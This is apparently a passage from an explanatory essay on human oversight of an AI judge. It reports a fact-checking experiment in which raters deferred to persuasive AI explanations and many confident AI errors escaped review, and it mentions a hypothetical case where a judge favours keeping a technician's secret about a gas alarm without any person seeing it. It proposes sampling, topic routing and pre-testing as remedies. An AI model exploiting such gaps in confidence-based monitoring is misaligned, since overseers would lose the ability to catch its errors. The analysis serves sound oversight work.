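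Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't help overall, because they did worse when the AI was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters might always defer to an assistant that gave a persuasive explanation. After the raters had more practice, even the quotations no longer helped.

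But this arrangement misses many of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. It was confident about the other 125, so nobody checked them. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. The gas alarm case could also go unchecked. If 48 of a judge's 50 attempts favour keeping the technician's secret, its confidence is 96% and no person sees the case.

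People can find common mistakes of this kind by checking a random sample of the confident verdicts. The AI was wrong about 7.6% of the sentences it was confident about, so a sample of 100 would contain about eight mistakes. For rare but recognisable cases, developers can select conversations by subject, for example by sending every conversation about a safety device to a person, however confident the AI is. They can also test the judge beforehand on 60 cases of each kind that people have already decided, as a panel could test the assistant. Covering a thousand kinds would take 60,000 human judgements, or one person-year at two minutes each.

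This makes the division of labour practical for every kind of unusual case that people have thought of. For kinds nobody has thought of, it works only if the AI is unsure when it should be. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was confident about more than half of the sentences it got wrong.
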